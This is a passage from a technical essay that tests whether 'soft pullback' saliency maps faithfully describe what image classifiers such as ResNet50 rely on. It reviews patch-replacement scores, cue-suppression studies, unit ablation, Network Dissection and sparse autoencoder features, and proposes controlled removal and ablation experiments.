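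Soft pullbacks are smoother than gradients by design, so they would have an advantage in such a test even if they were no more accurate. A fair comparison would blur the gradients until both kinds of map remove equally compact regions.

### What the patch scores for soft pullbacks establish

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced square patches of the photograph with random noise or flat grey, rather than using ROAR or ROAD, and compared the change in the logit with the change that each map predicts. Replacing whole patches is a sensible choice for images, and because they did not retrain the network, the scores concern the original one. But the noise and grey made the edited photographs clearly off-distribution.

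This matters most for Infidelity, the average squared error of the predicted changes, on which soft pullbacks have their clearest advantage. Before computing it, Satkiewicz and colleagues multiply each map by the factor that makes the error smallest. Suppose four noisy patches lower a logit by 8, 9, 9 and 10, mainly because any kind of noise disturbs the network.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Infidelity after rescaling |
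|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in the logit | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | |
| Map A predicts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Map B predicts | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 81 |

Map A does not show which patches matter more, but when multiplied by 9 it predicts the general fall almost perfectly. Map B correctly shows which patches matter more, yet its Infidelity is 162 times as high. A map can therefore achieve low Infidelity by predicting that every patch of noise will cause a fall.

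The reported numbers are consistent with this explanation. On ResNet50, replacing the gradient with the soft pullback lowers Infidelity by about 93%. Faithfulness Correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together, is unaffected by any drop common to all patches. It improves only from 0.24 to 0.39. The comparison is rough because the two scores use different patches, and a better map could also produce both results.

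A simple control would be to use the photograph itself as the map. For Infidelity, a map predicts the fall in the logit by multiplying each of its values by how much that pixel's value fell and adding up the results. Satkiewicz and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and draw the noise from the same range, so the photograph's average predicted fall is positive for any patch that isn't uniformly mid-grey. If this map also had a low Infidelity, the score would be poor evidence that soft pullbacks describe the network.

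SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, has a Faithfulness Correlation of 0.331 on ResNet50. Averaging soft pullbacks in the same way gives 0.326. Much of the single soft pullback's advantage on ResNet50 may therefore come from being less noisy than a single gradient, and changes to the gradient that need less computation might also reduce the noise. On VGG11, averaged soft pullbacks still score slightly higher than SmoothGrad, 0.545 to 0.513.

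Satkiewicz and colleagues describe these scores only as faithfulness under one particular protocol. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because replacing a patch removes everything in it. If the patch covers an ostrich's head, the eye, the beak, the feathers and some of the sky all disappear. The score can show that the map marks the right places, but it doesn't test the July claim, which is about the patterns people see there.

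### Texture against shape

Another approach removes one kind of cue, such as texture, from the whole image and leaves the others. It grew out of a dispute over a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They used a neural network to repaint one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of chairs, and asked people and ImageNet classifiers to name the result. People mostly went by shape and the classifiers by texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

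*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticises the design on several grounds. The supposed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up far more of the image than the shape's class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

A deeper problem is that a conflict between two cues measures which cue the network prefers, not whether it needs that cue to classify an image correctly. Suppose a cat's shape adds 2 to the cat logit and its fur adds 3, while no other class scores above 1 on an ordinary photograph of a cat. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 3 to the elephant logit, the network classifies the image as an elephant. But if we remove only the fur from the ordinary photograph, the cat logit is still 2, which is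 enough for the network to classify the image as a cat.

The 2025 study therefore suppressed one cue at a time. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. The researchers reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

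| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, newer training recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when local shapes in the images were broken up, but only a fifth when textures were smoothed. The finer grid divides a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and the coarser grid into pieces about 75 pixels wide. Structures between these sizes, roughly the size of an animal's head in many photographs, therefore seem to matter most.

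The comparison is not entirely fair because the edits were not equally strong. By the study's measures, the finer shuffle removed about 82% of the shape information and the smoothing filter removed about 48% of the texture. If the losses grew in proportion to the amount removed, ResNet50's reliance on local shape would be about twice its reliance on texture, down from three and a half times in the raw figures. This correction is rough because the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

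Shuffling also creates straight seams that natural photographs lack, and a finer grid creates more of them. The newer recipe's better results could mean that the network relies less on local shape, or only that its training made it more tolerant of such damage. The researchers acknowledge that some training methods resemble their edits. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet50 classified them confidently. Such photographs probably contain more evidence than the network needs, which would hide some of its reliance on what the edits remove.

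With two cues suppressed at once, performance was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and close to nothing with only colour. The lower performance with texture makes it less likely that texture could fully substitute for shape in a way that removing one cue at a time had missed.

This moderately supports Satkiewicz's claim. Satkiewicz and colleagues say that soft pullbacks recover coherent local structures, and standard networks do seem to rely on local shapes of some kind. Satkiewicz also found that newer ResNet50 weights gave less convincing pictures, which fits the weaker effect of shuffling under a newer recipe, though two sets of weights are too few to establish a connection. The shuffling experiment doesn't show which shapes the network uses, because shuffling a 6×6 grid would disrupt a neck just as much as an arrangement of edges that no viewer would recognise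 as part of an ostrich.

### Recognisable cues that do not belong to the object

A network may also rely on something recognisable that isn't part of the object. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, networks used a hospital tag to classify X-rays. ImageNet's photographs also contain regularities, ones that nobody planted. For example, if most photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, hands predict the label, and ordinary training encourages a network to use them.

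*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues) compared what people and networks find important in ImageNet photographs. The human data came mainly from an online game in which players marked the parts of a photograph they thought most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these choices with the gradient maps of 84 networks, on a scale where 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, at 38%, while the most accurate classifier reached only 22%. Compared with the networks, people tended to choose less of the surroundings and more of the object's parts, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

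This suggests that networks use context more than people do, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from gradients. In BlockMNIST, gradients highlighted a block that had no influence on the predictions. Noise in the maps would also lower the agreement score even if the network used the same parts as people. Testing whether a classifier uses the hands requires removing them from photographs of tench and checking its predictions.

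If the network does use fingers to recognise a tench, a soft pullback for "tench" that shows fingers is correct. The July sentence would also be true of it, since fingers are an interpretable pattern. Someone who expected a fish might still dismiss the map as faulty. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and trust a map because it shows a clear fish, even if the network would give the same answer for the hands alone. How well a pattern matches the viewer's idea of the class is therefore a poor guide to whether the network relies on it.

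### A removal test for soft pullbacks

A direct test would start with photographs that the network classifies correctly and compute PullbackAscent's pattern for the correct class. The obvious next step is to subtract the pattern from the photograph. If $x$ is the photograph and $d$ the pattern, both with their average brightness removed, then

$$x' = x - \frac{\langle x, d\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\,d$$

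removes exactly as much of the pattern as the photograph contains, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ means multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Subtracting more would draw the pattern's negative onto the photograph, which is a different edit from removing it.

Subtraction is precise, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the neck in the pattern lies a few pixels to the left of the real one, the fraction in the formula may be close to zero, and the edit will leave the real neck untouched. Second, a falling logit would prove little, because for very small edits, subtracting the gradient lowers the logit faster than any other change of the same size, even when the photograph looks the same afterwards. Soft pullbacks should therefore not have to lower the logit faster than gradients do, and a fall without a visible change shouldn't count in their favour.

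Inpainting avoids both problems. People who don't know the test's purpose would outline the parts they recognise in the pattern, such as the neck, and mark the same parts in the photograph. A generative model would then fill the marked region with plausible background. The model might draw another neck, because the rest of the bird implies one, so a second group would have to confirm that the neck is gone.

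Each removal needs comparison edits of the same area and compactness, since solid holes do more damage than scattered ones. One edit should replace a part of the same animal where the soft pullback is weak, and another should replace some background. All the edits should change the pixels by about the same amount on average. If removing the marked parts changes the decision in 30% of the photographs and the comparison edit on the animal changes it in 12%, only the difference of 18 percentage points is evidence that the classifier relies on those particular parts.

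A third comparison should remove the parts that people consider important without having seen any map. The game used by Fel and colleagues provides such choices for almost 200,000 ImageNet photographs. If removing these regions has the same effect as removing the soft pullback's, the network relies on recognisable parts, but the soft pullback adds nothing that a person couldn't have guessed from the photograph.

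Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell filled-in pixels from original ones, and the same method can check whether the edited images stay natural. The network fails more often when the inpainting is better. It should fail about equally often on the removals and on the comparison edits, because otherwise a difference in the classifier's outputs might come from the quality of the inpainting. Another check uses photographs with two objects. Removing the ostrich's neck should hardly affect the logit for a car parked behind it, and if that logit falls as well, the edit has probably disturbed the network in general.

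The network should not be retrained at any point. The experimenter should record whether "ostrich" still has the highest logit, and its lead over the next class, because a removal may weaken the evidence considerably without changing the answer. The lead can also shrink because the inpainting has added evidence for another class, for instance by making the ostrich look like a goose. In that case, the goose logit rises while the ostrich logit barely moves.

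Finally, the test has to remove cues in combination as well as one at a time, because some may be redundant. Four cues, such as the head, the neck, the plumage and the savannah behind the bird, give 15 combinations to remove, which is manageable. If the classification stays the same when all three parts of the bird are removed and changes only when the savannah is removed too, the background alone was enough to produce it, and a soft pullback that showed only the bird left out that cue.

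## What happens when units and paths inside the network are disabled

Ablation disables part of the network and leaves the photograph unchanged. Editing the photograph usually changes several things at once, and the damage itself can cause misclassification. If the network stops recognising ostriches when a unit that responds to necks is switched off, it relied on information in that unit's output.

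### How an ablation works

The researcher first chooses what to disable. In a convolutional network, this is usually one filter at every position in the image, treated as a single unit, but it can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number that a network computes from its input as a unit. The researcher then replaces the unit's value, runs the rest of the network without retraining it, and records the accuracy for each class.

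The measured effect of disabling a unit depends on the value that replaces its activity. Suppose a neck unit feeds into the ostrich logit with a weight of 1 and has an activity of 3 on an ostrich photograph.

| Replacement | New activity | Change in the ostrich logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 |
| The unit's mean over all photographs | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Its value on a photograph of a church | 0 | −3 |
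| Its value on another photograph of an ostrich | 2.8 | −0.2 |

The last replacement makes the unit look irrelevant because the other ostrich also has a neck. Replacement values should therefore come from images of other classes, and preferably from many images, since a single photograph of a swan would also show a neck.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) disabled more and more units of a CIFAR-10 network and found that setting them to their mean activity did more damage than setting them to zero. This happened even though the mean has the smallest average squared distance of any constant from a unit's real values. One possible reason is that ReLU units often output zero. If a unit has activity 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, setting it to zero changes its activity on only that one photograph, whereas setting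 it to its mean of 1 changes its activity on all ten. A result that appears with only one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence about the unit.

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance even when no unit is an exact backup for another. Suppose the score for "ostrich" is 2.5 higher than the next class's score, and four units each contribute 1 to that lead. Disabling one or two of them doesn't change the classification, but disabling three does. An experimenter who disables one unit at a time and counts correct answers will conclude that none of the four matters. Measuring the change in the lead would show that each one contributes. But if the network takes the maximum of two cues, the lead may not change until both cues are removed.

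### Damage to one class and damage to all of them

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on ostriches and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's total error increased.

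Selective units were not especially important. In an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, disabling selective units did no more damage than disabling others. Chen, Ding and colleagues likewise concluded in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network handles new data.

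In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an older classifier, which they trained on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. Disabling a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Disabling a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

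These findings are compatible because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. The loss in "bedroom" adds another 0.04, so the two classes account for about half of the total drop of 0.2. Disabling more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy on the most affected class more. The loss in a single class is the relevant measure for the July claim, because a network can rely on necks to recognise ostriches without needing them for any other class.

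Looking only at the worst-affected class can exaggerate a unit's importance. Suppose disabling a useless unit makes 2% of answers wrong and corrects another 2%, both at random. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 validation photographs per class, there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one class will lose 10 or more percentage points of accuracy by luck. This is less likely in the Places results because that validation set had 200 photographs per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also disabled random directions by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating them back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they disabled real units, so luck and general disruption don't explain the whole effect.

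They then disabled units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Disabling five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and disabling ten lowered it by more than 40, while disabling random units made almost no difference.

Not every unit specialises in this way. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all. Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same but individual units carried less information about particular classes. ResNet50 also uses batch normalisation, so removing single units may understate what it relies on.

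A large effect from disabling a few units also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned sensible features, because it can be a sign of memorisation. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels.

### Units with names

Class selectivity doesn't show which visual pattern a unit responds to. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) named units with a method called Network Dissection. For each unit, the method marks the 1% of positions with the highest activity across many images. It then compares the marked regions with those that a separate program labels with each of 1,825 concepts, such as "snow" or "head". The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, measured as the area in both regions divided by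 the area in at least one.

These names are approximate. One unit in a VGG-16 network trained on Places was named "airplane" with an overlap of 9%. If the two regions were the same size, only about 17% of each would lie inside the other. The unit still separated airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, although the network's training labels named only scenes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on a class and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.

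To find out what the network uses, Bau and colleagues disabled each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer and recorded the effect on every class. The four units whose removal most harmed recognition of "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and tested the removals on new ones, so they did not choose units to fit chance differences in the test set.

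| Units disabled | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that never predicted "ski resort" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the network had almost stopped recognising ski resorts after 20 units were removed. The other classes were barely affected. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average.

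The last row of the table suggests that the same 20 units are almost sufficient, but this is less certain because a network left with only ski-resort evidence might label too many scenes as ski resorts. It could score 77.7% by recognising 90% of ski resorts while giving the same label to about 35% of other scenes.

Bau and colleagues first found the units that did the most damage when disabled, then looked up their names. Their results therefore show that the most important units for ski resorts have plausible names, but not that units named "snow" are generally important for recognising snowy scenes. Showing that would require choosing units by name before measuring the damage.

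In a network that generates pictures of churches rather than classifying images, disabling the 20 units chosen as the best match for "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left buildings largely intact. But these units help to draw trees, unlike a classifier's units, which detect them.

Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence for classifiers. They used the match between units and named concepts to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when they disabled a unit. They fitted the prediction rule to three networks and tested it on two others, where it picked the right class 38.67% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a random choice among 365 classes. A unit's visual concept therefore helps predict which decisions depend on it, though most predictions were wrong.

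Names also describe how units behave on ordinary photographs, and may not fit how they behave on other images. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, and units for beds became active where there was no bed. So if PullbackAscent activates a neck unit, we still have to check that the new pattern looks like a neck.

### Training a network to do without selective units

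Ablation can show that a trained network uses a unit, but not that a network has to develop such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied this by changing what training rewards. They added the average selectivity of the units to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one encourages them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. Encouraging selectivity made the networks less accurate.

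The penalty might have spread selective responses over several units instead of removing them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for selective combinations of units and found that selectivity had fallen in these too.

These results are compatible with the damage found in individual classes. The performance of a network trained without selective units doesn't show that an existing network could lose its selective units without harm. They are different networks, just as a network retrained on photographs with missing pixels differs from the original. The results do weaken any argument that ResNet50 must rely on units for necks or beaks because recognising an ostrich requires them. The final layer, which Leavitt and Morcos excluded, has to be selective because its outputs are the classes themselves. A class-specific input map can therefore occur even when the units in earlier layers are very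 unselective.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A single unit can respond to several unrelated things, and a single cue can be spread over many units. Recent work therefore often disables features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If $h$ is the layer's activation, then

$$h = \sum_j a_j d_j + e$$

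where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $e$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Subtracting $a_j d_j$ from $h$ disables one feature and leaves everything else alone, including the error. If the researcher discards $e$ instead, the measured effect includes the autoencoder's mistakes. For example, if passing the full reconstruction through the network lowers a class's probability by 3 points, and removing a feature as well lowers it by 4, the feature accounts for only 1.

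*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed this sort of test for vision transformers. A researcher who thinks that a model identifies a bird by its blue plumage can suppress the feature for blue and see how the prediction changes. Unlike an input map, this method gives the researcher an experiment that could refute the explanation.

Disabling features can have little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier and accounted for the reconstruction error. Suppressing a feature only at the position where it was most active had almost no effect. Suppressing it at every position had a slightly larger effect but never changed the predicted class. Blurring the image had a much larger effect. The paper concludes that the features mark relevant parts of the image but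 that the classifier uses evidence spread over many features and positions.

It is plausible that the evidence is spread across several features, but blurring also removes everything else in the blurred area and makes the image less natural, so its effect is not directly comparable to that of suppressing one feature. Suppressing related features together would test this explanation, because it should do much more damage than suppressing one alone if the evidence is spread out.

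The name given to a feature also needs checking. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) studied CLIP, a transformer-based image model, and found that a feature isn't always active in the part of the image that activates it. Restoring the patches chosen by an attribution method recovered the feature's activity better than restoring the patches where it had been most active. Someone who names a feature from a heat map of its activity and then disables it may therefore draw a conclusion about the wrong cue.

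*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studied small artificial models, provides a useful control. It divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the intended output about as much as the others. In an image classifier, one could divide the loss of accuracy for "ostrich" by the average change for the other 999 classes.

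### Does the network work along strong paths?

Ablation could also test a claim based on soft pullbacks, that an important part of what the network computes follows strong paths. In the 2026 paper, a strong path is one that runs mostly through highly active units. Soft gates give such paths relatively more weight in the map. Satkiewicz and colleagues take the quality of their pictures and scores as strong evidence for the claim, and they mention that the idea might lead to methods for pruning networks.

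The pictures and scores are indirect evidence, because a less noisy map can look and score better for other reasons. A more direct test is to disable the weakly active units in the forward pass, separately for each photograph, and check whether the network still gives the same answer. The control is to disable the same number of active units at random.

This comparison is almost certain to favour strong paths. Suppose a layer has ten active units, five with activity 0.1 and five with activity 2, and all have equal outgoing weights. Disabling the five weak units removes about 5% of the total activity, while disabling five at random removes 50% on average. Disabling the weak units will therefore probably disrupt the network less, even if its weights are random. Weakly active units pass on little by construction, so it is unsurprising that the network can do without them.

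A fairer test compares removals that take away equally much of the signal. If unit $i$ has activity $a_i$ and a list of outgoing weights $w_i$, the share of the next layer's input lost by disabling a set $S$ of units is

$$r(S) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_i a_i w_i \right\rVert}$$

where the bars mean the length of the combined vector. One could disable weak units until $r$ reaches 10%, do the same with strong units that have small outgoing weights, and do it again with a random selection. If the network really works along strong paths, disabling the strong units should change more decisions even though the lost signal is equally large.

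This control matters because rescaling a unit's weights changes how active the unit is, and can change a soft pullback, without changing the product $a_i w_i$ or the network's output. If strong units matter only because their products are larger, the experiment shows only that large contributions matter, which is true of any network.

Disabling units also cannot isolate strong paths completely, because a strong unit lies on many paths that pass through weak units elsewhere. Since each logit is a sum over paths, one can instead record which gates are open in an ordinary run, then rerun the network with those gates fixed and only the strong units connected. This gives the part of each logit from paths made up entirely of strong units. Subtracting it from the full logit gives the part from all other paths.

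| | Ostrich | Goose |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through strong units only | 3 | 1 |
| All other paths | 1 | 2.5 |
| Full logit | 4 | 3.5 |

In this example, the strong paths give the network's actual answer and the remaining paths give a different one. If this happened for most photographs, the strong paths would be sufficient and necessary for most decisions, at least with the gates held fixed. The comparison would again be a random set of units that carries as much of each layer's signal as the strong paths do. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show whether training produced the difference.

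*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that disabling class-selective units lowers accuracy more early in training than later. The importance of at least some units therefore changes, which may count slightly against the hypothesis that the strong paths mostly settle early in training. But a selective unit need not be strongly active, and its paths might stay the same while other units learn to compensate when it is disabled. Applying the path split to copies of a network saved during training would test the hypothesis more directly.

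### Do the units behind the picture matter for the class?

Even if networks work along strong paths, the ostrich in a soft pullback might come from units that hardly affect the decision. Testing this requires finding the units that produce the picture and disabling them.

The soft pullback splits exactly into contributions from the units of a layer, provided that every path passes through that layer. In ResNet50, the last ReLU of each block meets this condition. Let $s_j$ be the backward signal that reaches unit $j$ from the ostrich logit, and let $v_j$ be the map one gets by starting the backward pass at that unit instead. The unit contributes $m_j = s_j\,\sigma(z_j/\tau)\,v_j$ to the full map $v$, and its share is

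$$q_j = \frac{\langle m_j, v \rangle}{\langle v, v \rangle}$$

The shares add up to 1. For a filter that covers the whole image, one adds its shares over all positions.

Some of the map may come from silent units, which output zero on the photograph. A soft gate lets these units contribute to the map, although disabling them would not change the network's output. If silent units supplied 40% of a map, that part could at most show what the network would respond to in a different image. Measuring this fraction requires no ablation and would be worth reporting for every soft pullback.

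For the main experiment, one would average the shares over training photographs of ostriches, choose the 20 units with the largest shares, and disable them on new photographs. Each chosen unit needs a partner from the same layer with a small share but a similar activity on ostriches and a similar length of $a_j w_j$. If accuracy on ostriches falls by 20 points when the chosen units are disabled and by 8 when their partners are, the difference of 12 is evidence that the units behind the picture matter particularly for that class. The experiment should cover around 100 classes, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a 12-point difference amounts to six photographs.

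The layer must not be too close to the output. In the last layer before the class weights, setting a unit to zero lowers the ostrich logit by exactly its activity times its ostrich weight. Removing units with large positive products would therefore lower the logit even if the picture showed nothing meaningful. Removing units in the middle layers is more informative because the effect has to pass through many later gates.

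The experiment should also compare the soft pullback with the ordinary gradient. Multiplying a unit's activity by the logit's gradient at that unit gives a simple estimate of the effect of disabling it, which can be used to choose another 20 units. This estimate may be hard to beat. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that in language models, such estimates predict the direction of an ablation's effect far more often than estimates from probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations. If disabling the units chosen by gradient does more damage than disabling those chosen by soft pullback, then the soft pullback is a worse guide to what the network uses, even though it gives a clearer picture.

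A unit may have a large share because of background texture, so none of this yet tests the part of the picture that people recognise. Viewers could outline the neck in the map, and researchers could then recompute the shares from the outlined pixels alone. Disabling the units with the largest shares should do more damage on photographs where the neck is visible than on those where it is out of frame. If the damage is the same in both, the units probably represent something other than the neck. If there is no damage in either, the units for the head and plumage should be disabled as well, because the network may be able to recognise the bird without its neck.
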